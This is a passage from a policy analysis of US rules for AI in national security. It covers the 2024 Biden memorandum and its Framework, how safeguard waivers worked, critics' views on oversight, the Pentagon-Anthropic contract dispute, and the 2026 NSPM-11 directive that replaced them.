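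The largest difference was in whom the rules protected. OMB's rules on consultation, notice, appeals and opt-outs covered the public in general, with various exceptions. The Framework included notice, consent and appeal only for federal employees, service members and people with job offers from an agency. An agency would normally have to notify an applicant who lost a job offer after an AI system flagged a security concern, but it would not have to notify a traveller whom a similar system placed on a watchlist.

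Toomey called the lack of notice and redress for individuals "a huge hole". The Framework suggested that agencies' oversight officials ensure adequate procedures for handling complaints about AI, but people can hardly complain about a system if they do not know that an agency has used it on them. Toomey allowed that the timing and form of notice could vary. Secrecy may justify delaying notice during an investigation or leaving out details, but it does not explain why the Framework required no notice to members of the public in any circumstances.

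### Other criticisms in the roundup

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the restrictions might go too far. He accepted the need for responsible use, but warned that China and other competitors would not respect American limits. He wanted officials to keep reviewing the prohibited and high-impact categories so that they did not unduly restrict useful work, especially since nobody could yet foresee all the technology's advantages. He named no particular use that the bans would wrongly prevent, and one is hard to find because the bans had so many exceptions. His concern applies better to the high-impact safeguards, since assessments and tests take time.

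Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, answered that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that agencies would adopt AI faster if they could trust it, CSIS reported. Allen and Goldston added that clear rules would reassure officials who feared breaking regulations they did not know about. This argument is plausible for an agency that has hesitated to use AI, but less so for one already using it that now has to produce an assessment.

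Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, welcomed the measures on computing power, government adoption and protection from espionage. But he thought the memorandum focused too much on norms and too little on developing AI in other countries, particularly in the Global South, where China was offering skills and infrastructure. The text supports his criticism. It mentioned equitable access to AI's benefits as a goal, but it required the State Department to write a strategy on norms and limited the Pentagon's study of joint development to "select allies and partners".

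Drexel also objected to the memorandum's emphasis on frontier models, because most AI that had transformed defence so far had little to do with them. Sam Bresnick made a similar point in expert reactions published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He wrote that the military uses of frontier models were largely unproven, and that the memorandum left out smaller models and the computing hardware that lets drones run AI on board. Both were judging by the models of 2024, whereas the memorandum rested on a forecast that general-purpose systems would replace specialised tools in many jobs. Past military successes could not show whether that forecast was right.

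Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, considered the memorandum a positive step but wanted the United States to lead negotiations on binding treaties. He proposed a framework convention on military AI, with separate protocols for technologies such as autonomous weapons. The memorandum instead endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding statement the United States had promoted since 2023. The Framework ordered American agencies to follow the declaration, but no other country could enforce that requirement.

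Chengeta also complained that the memorandum did not name the relevant branches of international law. He was partly mistaken, because section 4.2(b) required agencies to comply with "international humanitarian and human rights law", though it did not mention the law on when states may use force, international criminal law or environmental law. He was more persuasive on discrimination. The declaration referred to minimising "unintended bias", but he wrote that human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination whether or not anyone intends it. The same objection applies to the Framework's ban on discrimination, which depended on intent.

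Hendrix counted 22 uses of "human rights" in the memorandum, 45 of "safety" and seven of a phrase listing both along with civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. He argued that this language obscured the memorandum's main purpose, a plan to build AI into every part of the country's military, intelligence and police work. But the memorandum openly stated that plan as its second aim, and Sullivan stressed it in his speech on the day of the release. Word counts also cannot establish whether the promises were empty. That depended on the Framework's specific duties, which Hendrix did not discuss.

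He also argued that the government had become a "facilitator, a coordinator, and a customer" of a technology that a handful of companies controlled. The memorandum's terms support this, because they let the AI Safety Institute test a frontier model before its release only if its developer agreed.

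## Waivers, outside oversight and the replacement of the memorandum, 2024 to 2026

The White House memorandum directed agencies to set up processes for waiving the safeguards on high-impact AI. These processes were to balance the safeguards against the need to use AI for "critical agency missions and operations". The Framework set the terms for the waivers.

### How a waiver worked

Under the White House Framework, only an agency's Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver, and the officer could not delegate the decision. The steps were:

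1. The officer consulted the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", a phrase that made it possible to leave the privacy staff out.
2. The officer assessed the risks of the particular system in its particular setting.
3. The officer found in writing that following a safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do "exceptionally grave damage to national security".
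4. The officer told the agency's leadership immediately, and the department head and the President's national security adviser within three days, giving the waiver's scope, justification and evidence.
5. The officer kept a central record of waivers, reassessed each one if conditions changed significantly, and reviewed them all every year.

A waiver could drop one or more safeguards for a specific application. It lasted up to a year and could be renewed without limit, but it could not permit any of the nine prohibited uses. The grounds resembled those in the OMB guidance, except for the one about grave damage. That ground added little in practice, though it sounds like a high bar because the government uses the same phrase to define top secret information. An agency that could not show grave damage could still claim an unacceptable impediment.

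Suppose Homeland Security wanted to start using a face-matching tool, part of a national security system, before finishing realistic tests. Its Chief AI Officer could waive the tests for a year after finding that the delay would unacceptably impede screening. The national security adviser would soon learn the reason for the waiver, but the Framework gave the adviser no explicit power to reverse it.

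The public would learn less about each waiver. The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads each had to publish a yearly count of all waivers and of those still active. The face-matching tool would add one to Homeland Security's total, regardless of how many safeguards the waiver dropped or how many travellers the tool scanned. Privacy officers also had to describe every waiver in their annual reports under a 2007 law, but only as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allowed.

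### Rosen's assessment

In the Just Security roundup, Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at the publication and a former National Security Council staff member, called the memorandum a "watershed moment". She wrote that security agencies had until then followed a patchwork of rules and procedures and may have relied on different data streams. Their systems might not work together, and some agencies were less transparent and accountable than others. She considered the new interagency processes a crucial first step towards stronger governance.

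They also met part of a demand Rosen had made that August. In *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, Rosen (2024) argued that rules for armed forces alone would miss critical points in the "kill chain", the steps that lead to a strike, because intelligence agencies use AI to collect and sift the data. The principles in the Political Declaration on military AI were meant for states' "military organizations", which implied that the CIA need not follow them even when it identified targets. Rosen wanted governments to extend the declaration to every defence-related use of AI. Outside armed conflict, she wanted them to apply human rights law, which is more protective than the law of war. She also wanted allies to share technical tools as well as good practice, and to work with China on confidence-building measures. Unlike Chengeta, she thought the prospects for a binding treaty were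 slim.

For American agencies, the Framework closed the gap she had identified. It covered the intelligence agencies and applied the declaration's principles to any agency's use of AI "in military contexts".

Her main objection was to the waivers. They showed that "the executive branch is not tying its hands", which did not surprise her, but the lack of a mandatory external board troubled her because the intelligence community would run the waiver process while "grading its own homework". She treated the memorandum's "covered agencies" as the intelligence community alone, but the definition also included any other agency outside the Executive Office of the President that used AI in a national security system. Her objection therefore applied to more agencies than she suggested.

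Rosen found the memorandum's call for whistleblower protection encouraging but "hardly a substitute for proper oversight". The Framework supports her view. It directed agencies to let staff report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety to "relevant oversight officials", but it opened no new route to Congress. The officials could treat reports confidentially except in cases of "significant misconduct", so staff with the most serious allegations might have had the least protection. Whistleblowers can also report only problems that staff notice, and an operator who sees one wrong match at a time may never learn that a system fails more often for one ethnic group.

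She also criticised Jake Sullivan's speech at the National Defense University, in which he said that the United States must "win the competition for the 21st century". She wrote that this framing would not help build bridges to China and left little room for humility. She recalled an earlier speech at the university, evidently President Obama's 2013 address on drone strikes, from a time when the US government had also believed it could control a new technology without sacrificing its values. The memorandum was less one-sided than Sullivan's speech, because it ordered the State Department to write a strategy that included guidance on engaging with competitors.

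### Who would check the agencies

Rosen and Deeks both wrote about the Framework as if it were still to come, although the White House released it on the same day as the memorandum. The Framework answers some of their objections.

Deeks gave the administration "significant credit" for taking on the problem. But she argued that officials who work in secret should have to justify their decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray". Under the memorandum, reports went only to the President or the national security adviser, and she found no duty to report anything to Congress.

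The Framework provided for slightly more outside oversight than she could see from the memorandum. The 2007 law requires privacy officers to send their reports to congressional committees and to PCLOB, so both should have received some account of every waiver. The yearly inventory of high-impact uses, however, went to the national security adviser, so Congress might have learned that an agency had waived a safeguard without seeing the list of systems that were supposed to have it.

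Deeks also repeated her call for interagency review, this time proposing that the National Security Council lead it and that the bar for waiving it be high. The Framework did not provide for such a review. Each agency assessed its own uses under a governance board chaired by its Chief AI Officer or someone the officer chose. That officer also had to promote AI, remove barriers to its use, enforce the safeguards and decide when to waive them. Agencies had to meet at least yearly to harmonise their guidance, but they did not have to examine one another's systems.

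Patel complained that all the good work in the two documents would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Outsiders could not tell which programmes came under the Framework and which under the OMB guidance. She reserved judgment on the reports on waivers, because similar reports had often been sanitised and lacked detail.

She also doubted the internal offices that would write them. Homeland Security already had a civil rights office and a privacy office, but they had weak powers and little support from the leadership, and had consistently failed to stop religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. The Framework tried to strengthen such officials by having them report directly to the agency's head or deputy, who had to make sure they had enough information, expertise and money. But if an agency wants to use a system and one of these officials objects, the agency's head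 decides how much weight to give the objection.

Toomey likewise wrote that agencies would "continue policing themselves", and noted that neither document mentioned PCLOB. He added that the lack of notice and redress would leave people harmed by AI with little recourse in the courts.

### What survived 2025

Trump revoked the parent order on 20 January 2025, 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum. By then, agencies should have appointed Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards. The deadline for the safeguards was still three months away, and the first reports to the President were due in July. Trump was therefore in charge of nearly all the memorandum's enforcement.

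The revocation did not itself cancel the memorandum. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 required a review, after which officials were to suspend, revise or rescind only what conflicted with the new policy. The memorandum plausibly fell within that review, because Biden had issued it to fulfil section 4.8 of his executive order, but Trump left it formally in place for another 16 months. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, incorrectly writes that Trump's order told officials to "terminate" all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

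There is little public evidence that agencies carried it out. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2024) reported that it had no waivers and did not plan to issue any for the time being, but this referred to the OMB guidance, which did not cover national security systems. A CDAO page of self-assessment questions for AI projects links to the Framework as guidance, but this shows little more than that the office knew of it.

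In late January 2025 Trump dismissed PCLOB's three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of a quorum. Patel had noted three months earlier that the board was examining national security AI within its remit. The dismissals also weakened the Framework's waiver reports, which were to go to the board, because without a quorum it could no longer act on them as a body. An external board of the kind Rosen wanted would have needed protection against dismissals as well as a wider mandate.

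### The dispute with Anthropic

The next change arose from a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Rosen (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on the use of its models when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025. In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy memo required all contracts to include a standard "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, under a law meant for foreign threats and never before used against an American company.

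Rosen attributed the dispute to gaps in law and policy that predated Trump. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was internal policy rather than statute, and neither law nor policy had dealt adequately with AI that helps choose targets without firing at them. Companies had tried to fill the gap through contracts, which she considered no substitute for public rules. OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's clause, negotiated its own safeguards in private and without congressional oversight. In 2024 Rosen had expected more from policy than from law, though she was then writing mainly about international agreements. By 2026 she was stressing the lack of domestic "statutory frameworks or structured oversight processes".

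### NSPM-11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes the Framework.

| | The memorandum and Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, most of them with qualifications | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
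| Safeguards | Risk assessment, realistic testing, bias checks and human oversight for each high-impact use | General duties to test and secure AI, with a governance policy to follow within 90 days |
| Waivers | A Chief AI Officer may drop safeguards for a system | An agency head may keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy |
| Accountability | Chief AI Officers, governance boards, rights officials and a public count of waivers | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

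Under the Framework, a waiver released an agency from a safeguard, but under NSPM-11 waivers apply to contracts with suppliers. NSPM-11 requires agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policy. A waiver lets an agency keep such a supplier for up to a year. Agency heads must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but need not publish a count. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, a waiver could allow the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos, a model made by Anthropic.

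The policy also requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this requirement. But Deeks had hoped in 2024 that companies might restrain the government, and NSPM-11 discourages them from trying.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) argued that Biden's memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left troops exposed by fostering dependence on single vendors. Assessments and tests do take time, though neither White House document named a system they had delayed. The charge about vendors is weaker, because Biden's memorandum had ordered recommendations on simplifying procurement so that inexperienced companies could compete and the government could choose from a wide range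 of systems. The Pentagon also signed the contract at the centre of the Anthropic dispute under Trump, not Biden.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the opposite case in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objected that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights but has no equivalent of the Framework's concrete rules. It was also concerned that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although non-citizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

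Others saw less of a break. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, found "more continuity than change", especially in the principle that humans in the chain of command remain responsible. He doubted that the administration could be trusted to apply that principle, because accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" either, and praised the emphasis on testing and control. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad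 Carson, welcomed the memorandum's plans for technical staff and testing.

Much of the disagreement arises because commentators compare NSPM-11 with different policies. Klare described it as a turn towards caution because he compared it with Trump's own hands-off policies of 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compared it with Biden's memorandum and described a decisive shift towards speed. Horowitz and Shanahan are right that the broad principles survived, but the Framework's value lay in its procedures. NSPM-11 has no list of high-impact uses, no inventory and no required role for privacy officers.

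The agency that wanted to monitor critics of a border policy at least had to assess and test the software under the Framework. Under NSPM-11, it can argue that monitoring is not censorship, and that surveillance its own lawyers have approved is neither unauthorised nor unlawful. In his half of the assessment, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, also pointed out that NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance without specifying who decides what is lawful. He wanted Congress to write the ban, the new weapons rules and the accountability measures into its defence and intelligence bills.

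### The policies that were due

NSPM-11 orders a replacement for some of what it removed, which EPIC did not mention. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy for AI in national security systems. The policy was to be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's 2025 guidance for other federal AI. Since that guidance kept minimum practices, a policy that followed it closely could restore many of the safeguards, and might bring the security agencies closer to the single baseline that Patel and Toomey had sought in 2023. Until the new policy took effect, these systems had no government-wide set of minimum practices, only individual agencies' policies.

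The Pentagon had the same deadline for revising its directive on autonomous weapons, which it must now review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive, which dates from 2012, had never had a fixed revision cycle. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) also favoured an update, arguing that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. CSIS wanted a broader definition that covered both the weapon at the end of a kill chain and the software that links the chain's steps.

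The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, though it had moved faster on the weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that two months later officials set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

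By 3 October, security agencies also had to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing AI. Under NSPM-11, they are expected to publish the strategy, and to publish the testing methods "where appropriate". NSPM-11 includes no such expectation for the governance policy that is to replace the Framework, so the public may not learn which safeguards the new policy contains.
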